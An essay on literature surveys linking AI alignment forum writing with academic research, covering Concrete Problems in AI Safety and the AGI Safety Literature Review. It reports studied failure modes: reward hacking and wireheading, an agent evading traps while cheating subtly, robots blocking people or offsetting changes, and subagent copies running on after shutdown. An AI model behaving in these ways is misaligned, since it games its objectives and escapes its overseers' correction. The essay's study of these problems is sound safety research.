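# Literature surveys written to connect AI alignment research with academic work

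## Two literatures and the surveys meant to join them

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, would do best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) takes this example from a standard AI textbook and points out that the instruction should have been about how clean the floor is. The vacuum cleaner's owner would notice the problem and change the instruction. A system more capable than its owners might not allow the change, since any system that selects actions to complete a task has a reason to keep people from switching it off.

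Much of the early writing on this larger worry appeared on web forums, personal blogs and in small institutes' reports, where academic researchers rarely read or cited it. Three surveys, from 2016, 2018 and 2020, are the main attempts to present it to academics in terms they already used.

### Forums, institutes and agendas

The separation owes a good deal to the history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a funder that assessed MIRI for a grant in 2016, credits it with writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. MIRI mainly wrote for the public and helped run a conference until 2013, when it made technical research its main work. It was outside mainstream academia, and its topics often belonged to no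 academic subfield, so there was no obvious journal for work on them and few people had the background to referee it. The wish to work quickly also contributed to the separation. According to *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), alignment researchers share ideas across many media to move faster, and they post a substantial portion of their work on the Alignment Forum, a curated community site.

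Forum literature is alignment work posted on LessWrong (a community blog about rationality), the Alignment Forum, Arbital or personal blogs, without journal or conference review. A typical example is "Value is fragile", a 2009 LessWrong post by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. A research agenda is a more formal document in which a group lists the problems it thinks people should work on. MIRI's first was *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which reserves the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Later writers also use the word for present-day systems.

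Agent foundations, the subject of that agenda, is the mathematical study of idealized agents. It includes decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A typical problem is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In the version in a philosopher's blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, both prisoners get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 10 years. Standard causal reasoning holds the other prisoner's choice fixed. Confessing then means 0 years instead of 1 if the other stays silent, and 5 instead of 10 if the other confesses, so each should confess. But an exact copy will do whatever the original does, so the only possible outcomes are 5 years each or 1 year each, and silence looks better. Soares and Fallenstein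 want a theory that respects such logical ties between agents with no physical influence on each other. They do not have one, and they raise difficult questions, such as whether a program is still a copy if someone rewrites it in another language, or if it makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

A bridging survey presents alignment problems to academic researchers and links them to existing academic fields. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) is one such survey, written for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) A journal could also connect the two literatures. Hutter is on the advisory board of a planned alignment journal, which its founders describe in *An alignment journal coming soon*.

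### The reinvention complaint

Critics in academia complained that alignment writers restated known academic results without citing them, while alignment writers said academics ignored alignment work.

Some of the best statements of the first grievance came from the forums themselves. An early one, *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, argued that LessWrong's standard philosophical positions had been standard for half a century among followers of the Harvard philosopher W.V. Quine. Another post, *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent*, says the community is often criticized for reinventing ideas and proposes a public database matching the community's concepts to academic ones.

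A researcher at Ericsson drew up a more technical list in the LessWrong post *Alignment gaps*. Its clearest example is debate, a proposal in which two AI agents exchange statements and a human judges which gave the better information. The preprint that introduced the idea does not mention some two decades of research on argumentative dialogues, in which autonomous agents make claims under formal rules about which moves are legal, who may answer whom, and what counts as a good outcome. Researchers have since formalized AI debate in those terms, which is fairly strong evidence that the older work was relevant. The same post connects value alignment to computational social choice (the study of how to combine many people's preferences) and the reverse-engineering of neural networks to formal verification. The post dates from 2024 at the earliest, after all three main surveys, so the surveys had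 not ended the habit of overlooking related academic work.

The second grievance is harder to document, because neglect leaves few traces. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) recalls that in 2022 academics were not engaging with a lot of good independent safety work. It also recalls that research posts on LessWrong had thin related work sections or none, and that some people disliked writing them because it felt like being made to share credit with academics. Open Philanthropy partly blamed MIRI. It thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or unwilling to work on it for fear of the association.

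Academics sometimes read the work and still found it lacking. The philosopher who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for a philosophy journal. The referee admired many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts and agreed that the paper made a significant point, but thought it fell short on clarity, coherence of argument and placing itself in the existing literature. For much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to define expected utility just as several well-known causal decision theorists do, while presenting their theory as a rival to causal decision theory. The referee recommended major revisions, but the editors, who had already seen one round of revisions, rejected the paper.

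Open Philanthropy ran a larger test of the same kind. It had seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers review recent MIRI papers. With one notable exception, they found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. MIRI had predicted this, saying that reviewers would need more back-and-forth than they had time for, and that the result was likely whether or not the research was making progress. If so, the reviews are weaker evidence about the research than they seem, though this is an awkward defence for any field to rely on.

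The usual reply to the charge of reinvention is that the two groups were asking different questions. Soares and Fallenstein give this reply in their agenda. They do cite earlier work on decision theory, by Wald, Jeffrey, Lewis, Joyce and Pearl, but observe that no existing method of counterfactual reasoning answers their question. They want a procedure that identifies the best action available to a given agent in a given environment, even when other agents run the same algorithm. Philosophers typically want to know what makes a choice rational, while an engineer wants to know which decision rule to build, and the best rule to build might sometimes recommend choices that a philosopher would count as irrational. The referee grants that the engineer's question makes sense, but doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is the best answer even to that question, since someone could set out to punish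 agents that follow it.

The reply is less clear-cut than it looks. Rob Bensinger writes in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studies the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination expose gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, not because it wants to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Philosophers would recognize this reason, and the closer the two questions are, the more the philosophers' literature ought to matter.

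A commenter on *Alignment gaps* put the reply more bluntly, saying that some of the complaints were like asking why a paper on human psychology had not cited one on mice. The post's author answered that researchers don't need to cite everything relevant, only to run a quick search on similar keywords and address any closely related work they find. By that standard, the reply is strong for decision theory but weak for debate. The 2026 post's writer thinks that people who dismissed safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong, but that the academic literature often holds useful ideas, though rarely the exact answer.

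### Forerunners, 2013 to 2016

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy released an extensive early survey as a technical report in July 2013. In a post on his own blog, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala (2013) called it the paper he was proudest of. The LessWrong announcement, which had the same title, reported more than 250 references and credited "a great many" of the site's readers with comments on drafts. The journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), appeared on 19 December 2014 in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal and not an obvious place for a machine learning researcher to look. It sorted the proposals into things society might do, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from the inside. It cited LessWrong posts, including "Value is fragile", in the same numbered list as journal articles.

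Four days later MIRI released its first agenda. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-improving agents, realistic world-models and value learning. MIRI named this agenda "Agent Foundations" only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second one.

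Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to hand over to AI systems. They considered program verification (proving that software meets its specification) crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it. Some of the gap between the two literatures was therefore deliberate, since anyone who looks for problems that few academics study will find few academic papers to cite and few academic readers.

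Russell, Dewey and Tegmark instead put verification first. Their paper, published in *AI Magazine* in 2015 (online in 2016), drew on a conference held that year and was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They sort research on robust AI under four headings. The question for verification is "Did I build the system right?" and for validity "Did I build the right system?" Security covers manipulation by outsiders, and control covers whether people can still fix the system once it is running. They apply the headings first to the short term, with self-driving cars and weapons as examples, and then to the long term, where MIRI's problems appear. Corrigibility falls under control, whose short-term version concerns handing a vehicle back to its driver. Logical uncertainty falls under validity, near Eric Horvitz's and Russell's work on reasoning with limited computing resources.

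Russell and colleagues' reference list contains all six of MIRI's supporting papers and the agenda itself, so translation into academic terms was well under way before any of the three main surveys appeared. But those sources were institute reports and a workshop paper. Ideas from forums took a less direct route. Wei Dai, for example, first set out updateless decision theory on LessWrong, but when Soares and Fallenstein say that it outperforms causal decision theory, they cite an undergraduate honours thesis from Arizona State University. Russell and colleagues cite the same thesis.

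In May 2016, MIRI announced its second agenda, which concerned systems that descend from present-day machine learning. MIRI saw a fair bit of overlap between this agenda, the 2014 agenda and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the first of the three main surveys. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, MIRI cancelled the second agenda when two of its researchers left.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, restates alignment worries as problems in machine learning. The six already knew MIRI's agenda, since they include all four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. The 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues collects references on AGI safety and shows the connections among nine research agendas, two of them MIRI's. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch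 and David Krueger, goes through existing areas of AI research and discusses how each bears on the risk of human extinction.

### What a survey might change

A survey might change what its readers know about, what they work on, or what they cite, and it can change one of these without the others. Someone may learn about corrigibility from a survey and go back to working on computer vision. Someone else may take up a problem from a survey and cite only the survey, not the forum post behind it. If enough people did that, a survey could spread forum ideas widely while keeping forum posts out of reference lists.

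The texts show what a newcomer could learn from them and how much background that would take. Finding out whether newcomers did learn it requires testimony, and the value of that testimony depends on who gives it. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* welcomed *Concrete Problems* as an agenda accessible to a much broader community, but it was written by someone already involved, so it is weak evidence of how the paper struck that broader community.

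If a survey changes what researchers work on, publication data should show a rise in papers on the problems it names, but that rise would be hard to attribute to the survey. The same donor's list of signs that the field was growing includes both *Concrete Problems* and a round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, and a count of papers cannot separate the effect of a survey from the effect of money that arrived at about the same time. Researchers' own accounts of why they changed topic help a little.

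Citations are the easiest of the three to count, using the surveys' reference lists and later papers that cite them, but people are probably also most likely to read too much into them. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* describes how its author used to press forum writers to add such sections, hoping they would have to read the academic literature first. That hope weakened over several years of reviewing for machine learning conferences, because many of the sections misrepresented the papers they cited or suggested that the writer had read only the abstract. Language models have since made it even easier to write these sections without reading the papers.

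## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016): alignment worries restated as machine learning problems

The first of the three surveys, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), appeared in June 2016. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of a machine learning system.

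Amodei explained the choice two months later in a podcast interview, Conn's *Transcript* (2016). Machine learning researchers had already written about such failures, but in largely separate subfields, and much of the work predated the recent progress in neural networks. Amodei had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines smarter than humans and found their work thought-provoking, but he wanted to stick to systems that people were building or soon would be.

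The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. A machine learning system has an objective function, a formal measure of success, such as the share of words a speech recognizer gets right. The designer may choose the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check often how well the system meets it, because checking means asking a person. Even with the right objective, a system can do harm while it is still learning, or because it learned from unsuitable data. The paper groups five problems under these causes and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outcomes of its actions more than others.

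### The five problems

Negative side effects come from an objective that covers one task and leaves out everything else. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The older worry is that a powerful machine will wreck whatever its instructions don't mention, and "Concrete Problems" cites a 2012 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong on "reduced impact." It connects this worry to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. A program that reasons about an action needs a compact way to represent everything the action does not change. The paper also points to reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that studies whether a system can still get back to a safe state.

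Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with clean offices, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The second case is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An older worry is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. A few theorists had studied this in idealized agents, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses it alongside more ordinary cases. In one, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC. In another, an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, so they get more clicks and become more popular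 still.

Scalable oversight addresses the worry that people cannot check everything a capable system does, which the paper takes from an informal online essay by Paul Christiano, one of its authors. In the paper's example, the robot has to throw out stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones, and it would be impractical if it asked everyone in the office about every object. The paper restates the problem as "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the agent sees its reward on only some attempts, say a random 10%, but is evaluated on all of them. The name links the problem to semi-supervised learning, an established field that trains systems on partly labelled data.

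The last two problems needed much less translation into machine learning terms. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping an agent from doing serious harm while it tries out new actions. The paper's example is a robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers already worried about this because robot helicopters can crash while learning to fly, and the paper calls it arguably the most studied of the five problems. It refers readers to existing reviews and summarizes the main remedies, such as practising in simulation or exploring only where mistakes are recoverable.

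Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap. Amodei knew the problem from speech recognition, where a system trained on clear, unaccented speech did terribly on accents and noise, often with high confidence. The paper connects distributional shift to work in statistics and econometrics. One standard correction weights each training example by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. If accented speech makes up 10% of the training data but 50% of what the system will hear, each accented clip gets a weight of five. This works only if the relation between sound and words stays the same, which nobody can test without labelled data from the new conditions.

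The five problems have different histories. By its own account, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly reviews earlier work on safe exploration and distributional shift, and is more exploratory on side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, oversight, where less work existed. Those three also have the clearest roots in alignment writing, and listing them with the other two associated them with established research.

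### One translation in full

Armstrong's post, *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, begins with an AI that could fill the universe with paperclips. He gives it the modest goal of making up to a thousand paperclips and penalizes it for how much its existence changes the world. To measure this change, he imagines sending the AI's source code down a wire where a random event might erase it, then compares forecasts of the world with and without the erasure. The comparison could use millions of indicators, such as every country's GDP and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. He asks readers whether the mathematics for this already exists.

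Amodei and colleagues keep the penalty and shrink the world to a room with a box and a vase. They describe the penalty mostly in words. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as a formula:

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world is from some baseline state, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose moving the box earns 10 points by the short route, through the vase, and 9 by the slower route around it. Let *d* be the number of objects in the room that have changed by the end, including the box, since it has moved.

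| Robot's choice | Task reward | Changes | Total if *β* = 0.5 | Total if *β* = 3 | Total if *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 10 | 2 | 9 | 4 | −10 |
| Around the vase | 9 | 1 | 8.5 | 6 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, or a small one, the robot breaks the vase. With a weight of 3, it goes around the vase, although the designer never specified that vases matter. With a weight of 10, it stays where it is, because the penalty for moving even the box is larger than the reward. Any weight between 1 and 9 gives the behaviour the designer wanted.

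Penalizing changes can make a robot interfere with people if the baseline is the room as the robot first found it. Suppose a colleague comes in to eat a sandwich that was on the desk. The eaten sandwich counts as one more change, so the robot loses 3 points at a weight of 3. If it would lose only 1 point for blocking the colleague, it will block the colleague. Amodei and colleagues foresaw this problem, and Krakovna and colleagues built a test for it, a small simulated sushi restaurant in which an agent with this baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.

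A better baseline might be the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The customer then gets the sushi, but the robot can fail in a different way. In another example, a vase on the belt is about to fall off, and the robot gets 10 points for removing it. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a change and loses the robot 3 points. The robot can keep the vase safe for a total of 7 points, or collect the 10 points and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A commenter on Armstrong's post had predicted a more extreme version, in which the AI deploys nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. Doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

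To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. But undoing a change is sometimes desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The new baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

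A poor measure of change can also cause problems. One obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Once it has broken one vase, it can't, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead average, over all possible states, how much harder each one has become to reach. With two vases there are four states, since each vase is either whole or broken, and all four are reachable at the start. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach and raises the penalty to 0.75. In small simulated worlds, this measure and the latest-action baseline together avoided the sushi, conveyor-belt and hundred-vase failures. Krakovna and colleagues call that a bare minimum, not a complete solution.

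A deeper difficulty is that not every change matters. A robot's movements may alter next month's weather, but people will mind only if the result is something like a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the existing measures still need some notion of which effects are good or bad. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), agreed that a measure that includes no human values probably cannot be useful. This is a problem because a general penalty was meant to spare designers from spelling out what people value.

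The translation was still useful because it gave researchers a formula with three adjustable parts and failures they could reproduce on a small grid, which Armstrong's circus tickets did not. But it also lowered the stakes. Armstrong wanted reduced impact because a superintelligent AI might leave people no time to correct their errors, whereas the designer of a box-moving robot can replace a broken vase and adjust *β*. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) separately continued work on the original version, looking for a definition of low impact that would hold even for a very powerful AI with a dangerous goal.

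### Neighbouring fields and the missing superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* briefly describes other groups working on AI safety near its end. It most warmly praises researchers on cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control, such as aircraft) for formally verifying an aircraft collision avoidance system, though it notes that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. Under the heading "Futurist Community", it lists the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, for work on AI systems that learn or carry out humanity's preferences, and MIRI, for work on very advanced AI. It credits MIRI with studying some of the paper's own topics, including wireheading, but at a "more philosophical level" and without much attention to modern machine learning. This description was about right for MIRI's earlier work, but not for its second agenda,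 the subject of MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives fairness, privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy a single question each and a few references. The question for fairness is how to make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate, and for security it is what an adversary can do to them. The paper calls this research urgent and says that much of it overlaps with research on accidents. Amodei's example of distributional shift in the interview, for instance, was as much a fairness failure as a technical one. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, partly because most of the people in its training data were white.

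*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mostly sets superintelligence aside. Its introduction says that accidents can be discussed without invoking such extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the announcement on Google's research blog, went further and called the five problems "minor issues today". But Amodei said in the interview that the same problems in a system more powerful than humans would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes, and he called his difference with the AI safety community "more tactical". He wanted problems that let researchers run a test, see what happened and try again.

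The tactic seems to have helped the paper's reception. MIT Technology Review presented Google as looking for a "middle way" on the dangers of AI, and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical". Amodei also found AI researchers very positive. His example was Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, who told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. Etzioni already had some connection to the subject, as the paper cites a 1994 call he co-wrote for research on a "first law of robotics". Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper on behalf of Open Philanthropy, but disclosed that the four advisers among its authors were also friends. Most of this evidence comes from the authors and people close to them, and it shows that people approved of the paper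 but not that they changed what they worked on.

In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one of them, apparently Olah, remembers "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. This co-founder talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

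Restating alignment worries as machine learning problems left very little room for some of the older ideas. Corrigibility, a main topic of MIRI's first agenda, appears mostly as a parenthesis in the discussion of side effects, which calls the shutdown issue "an interesting problem in its own right". The paper mentions the darker possibilities only in passing. For example, it notes that an agent whose reward comes from a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person, and that a capable agent might recognize a trap for reward hackers and avoid it while cheating in less obvious ways. A newcomer could easily miss these remarks and conclude that the subject was mostly about cleaning robots.

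### Raji and Dobbe's critique

A different objection is that the paper was too narrow even about the present. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compare three of the five problems with failures of deployed systems. They wrote this short workshop paper at the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies the social effects of AI.

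For safe exploration they use two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review what their drivers did but rarely did so, and US accident investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture". An engineer might overlook this and conclude that the system lacked a plan for an absent supervisor. In the second crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but had come to rely on it too much. Both cars had a working safety mechanism, but it depended on a person who was not paying attention.

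Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released viewing records for the contest, and subscribers sued over their privacy. The harm came from the company's decision to release the data, not from anything an AI agent did, and they say the same of other harms from building AI, such as badly paid data labelling. For scalable oversight, they use IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records from the developers, so they trained Watson on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators approved an important new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

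Raji and Dobbe conclude that real failures mostly come from how companies, users and other affected people deal with a system, and that a small group of developers should not decide alone what counts as safe. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar case against the International AI Safety Report.

One could reply that Amodei and colleagues never claimed to cover all this. They define accidents narrowly, say they strongly support work on privacy, fairness and policy, and warn that their methods would not replace testing or careful design. In the interview, Amodei defended this division of labour, saying that research is a process of specialization and that not everyone can work on everything. The reply works well for Netflix, which deliberately released the records, so the release was not an accident in the paper's sense. It also works for Watson, because Amodei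 and colleagues warn under scalable oversight about learning from a substitute that is easier to evaluate than the real goal. It works for the car too, since a car that recognized pedestrians and trucks would not have needed an alert driver.

It works less well for the crashes themselves. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests human oversight as one approach to safe exploration, and warns that a machine may need to ask too often or act too fast for people to judge. It does not discuss a person who has stopped watching. That omission falls within the paper's chosen subject, and addressing it takes knowledge of how people and companies behave. However, Raji and Dobbe chose their four cases to fit three problems, so the cases cannot show how common such failures are.

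Later writers have mostly tried to join the two approaches. At a workshop that Stanford HAI (2024) reported on, the philosopher Seth Lazar called for deep technical work and an equally strong understanding of incentives and power. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety research should judge efforts to reduce bias, misinformation and privacy harms on their merits, and not treat them as marginal.

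### The list in the age of language models

The 2016 paper mentions language models about once, as systems that might confidently produce offensive text. The co-founder who recalled the political project also thinks the list "hasn't held up that well" and that its problems are not really the right ones.

That judgement seems too harsh on two of the problems, scalable oversight and reward hacking. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. These judgements are slow and expensive to collect, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" is one way to reduce how much people have to judge, by having a model compare its own behaviour with a written list of principles. Reward hacking is still a problem for a related reason. When a second neural network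 stands in for the human judges, the model being trained can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. The 2016 paper warned that learned reward functions would be open to inputs that fool them, and *What Is AI Safety?* still lists resistance to such inputs, called adversarial robustness, as a typical topic of technical safety research.

The problem of side effects has changed more. A language model's training data already shows that people dislike broken vases, so its instructions matter less than whether training rewards it for using that information. The problem returns when a model works as an agent on someone's computer. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a program that removes a virus should not delete other files. Distributional shift remains a concern for any system that receives unfamiliar requests. Safe exploration is probably the least pressing of the five problems, because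 bad answers produced during training usually do no damage.

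## The AGI Safety Literature Review (2018): a map of nine research agendas

*AGI Safety Literature Review*, the second of the three surveys, begins with superintelligence, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mostly set aside. Everitt and colleagues wrote it at the Australian National University (ANU) as an accessible, up-to-date collection of references on the risks of AGI. They give two reasons for studying the safety of a machine that did not exist and might never exist. One is precaution, just as a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings even if an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The other is intellectual interest in how humans could control machines more intelligent than themselves.

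"AGI Safety Literature Review" was meant to help new researchers enter the field, and to show traditional AI researchers which problems and design ideas the AGI safety community was considering. Its opening pages are more useful to traditional researchers, who may first want to know why anyone should worry, than to newcomers who already take the problem seriously and mainly want a reading list. They explain Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine could still have the goal of making paperclips. They also report surveys in which AI researchers' median guesses for the arrival of AGI fell between 2040 and 2061, and give some objections to the idea of runaway self-improvement, such as that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

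The review exists in two versions. Everitt and colleagues posted the longer one online in May 2018, with about 20 pages of text and 13 of references. A nine-page version appeared in the survey track of that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. To shorten it, they cut their discussions of the risks AGI might cause, moral theory, and designs copied from the human brain. They also cut a paragraph on decision theory and the proposals for confining an AGI or setting traps that would disable it. The short version prints only some of the references and refers readers to the longer one for the rest in a footnote, which is awkward for a paper meant to collect references. The page limit probably explains these cuts better than caution does, because the short version still includes the paperclip example and runaway self-improvement.

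### Nine agendas in one figure

The review's first figure has nine boxes, one for each agenda, with lines joining related problems. Six boxes summarize published documents: MIRI's two agendas, the paper by Russell and colleagues (under the name of the Future of Life Institute, FLI), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a collection of small test environments from DeepMind, and a Berkeley report on computer systems for AI. Everitt and colleagues inferred the other three agendas from the recent publications of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and ANU itself.

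| Group | Problems in its box |
|---|---|
| MIRI, agent foundations | Value specification, error tolerance, reliability |
| MIRI, machine learning | Informed oversight, mild optimization, conservative concepts, measures of impact, imitation of humans, detection of ambiguity, goals that generalize, instrumental incentives |
| FLI | Validity, control, verification, security |
| OpenAI and others (*Concrete Problems*) | Safe exploration, reward corruption, scalable oversight, distributional shift, negative side effects |
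| DeepMind | Side effects, reward gaming, interruptibility, self-modification, behaviour when the supervisor is absent, safe exploration, adversaries, distributional shift |
| UC Berkeley | Adversarial, continual and shared learning; robust and explainable decisions; secure enclaves; AI architectures |
| FHI (inferred) | Reward learning, interruptibility, data corruption, side effects, oracles, distillation, safe exploration |
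| CHAI (inferred) | Reward learning, corrigibility |
| ANU (inferred) | Reward and data corruption, corrigibility, self-modification, decision theory |

Much of the figure's value is in showing that different groups had different names for similar problems. For example, DeepMind's "interruptibility" is close to what MIRI called "error tolerance" and, in other papers, "corrigibility". But the figure also adds to the confusion, because its box for *Concrete Problems* replaces that paper's term, "reward hacking", with "reward corruption", a term from Everitt's own work.

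The Berkeley report is a surprising choice, since Everitt and colleagues admit that its connection to AGI "has all but vanished". But including it puts ordinary computer science alongside MIRI's problems, so someone who works on secure hardware can find a familiar subject there. A line in the figure means only that two problems are related, so a student looking for a thesis topic couldn't tell from it which problem needs solving first.

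### Seven shared problems and five neglected ones

The review sorts the problems that recur across the agendas into seven clusters. The largest, value specification, is about getting an AGI to work towards the right goals, and includes reward hacking and side effects. In one example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to race a boat, but it went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of trying to win, because its reward function was slightly wrong. The main remedy in the review is to have the system learn its reward function from people, either by watching what they do or by asking them to compare short video clips. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A chess player who gives away a queen may be playing badly or trying to lose, and without some assumption about how people err, the system can't infer what they want from their actions.

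Reliability means that an agent keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. The third cluster is corrigibility. Security covers resistance to adversaries. The AGI Safety Literature Review reports a "breakthrough" in this area, in which researchers formally verified the behaviour of neural networks with 300 nodes in eight layers, though these networks were very small even by 2018 standards.

Safe learning includes safe exploration, from the 2016 list. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent makes around a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, before it learns its task. One group trained a second network on human-labelled examples to block dangerous actions. This network prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. Everitt and colleagues also put distributional shift in this cluster, though it fits less well because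 it often causes harm after training.

The review's intelligibility cluster combines Berkeley's work on explainable decisions with MIRI's work on informed oversight, which is about how a system can help its overseer judge what it does. The last cluster, societal consequences, covers law, economics, politics and war, and only FLI's agenda was broad enough to include it. Scalable oversight, one of the five concrete problems from 2016, appears in the figure but isn't named in any cluster.

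A second list contains five problems that had received less attention. One is that an AGI might create subagents to help with its task, for example by running copies of its own code on other machines. If its operators shut down the original, the copies may keep running, and they may have made copies of their own.

Paul Christiano raised the problem of malign belief distributions in a blog post about the "universal distribution", an idealized way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts what an agent will observe, and each extra bit of length halves the program's weight. Some short programs might simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If the inhabitants worked out that an agent was using the distribution to make decisions, they would have a reason to make their world's output match the agent's observations for a while and then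 change it to influence those decisions. Everitt and colleagues compare this to aggressive memes, which cause similar trouble for human reasoning. They say it is unclear how far the problem would affect any practical agent.

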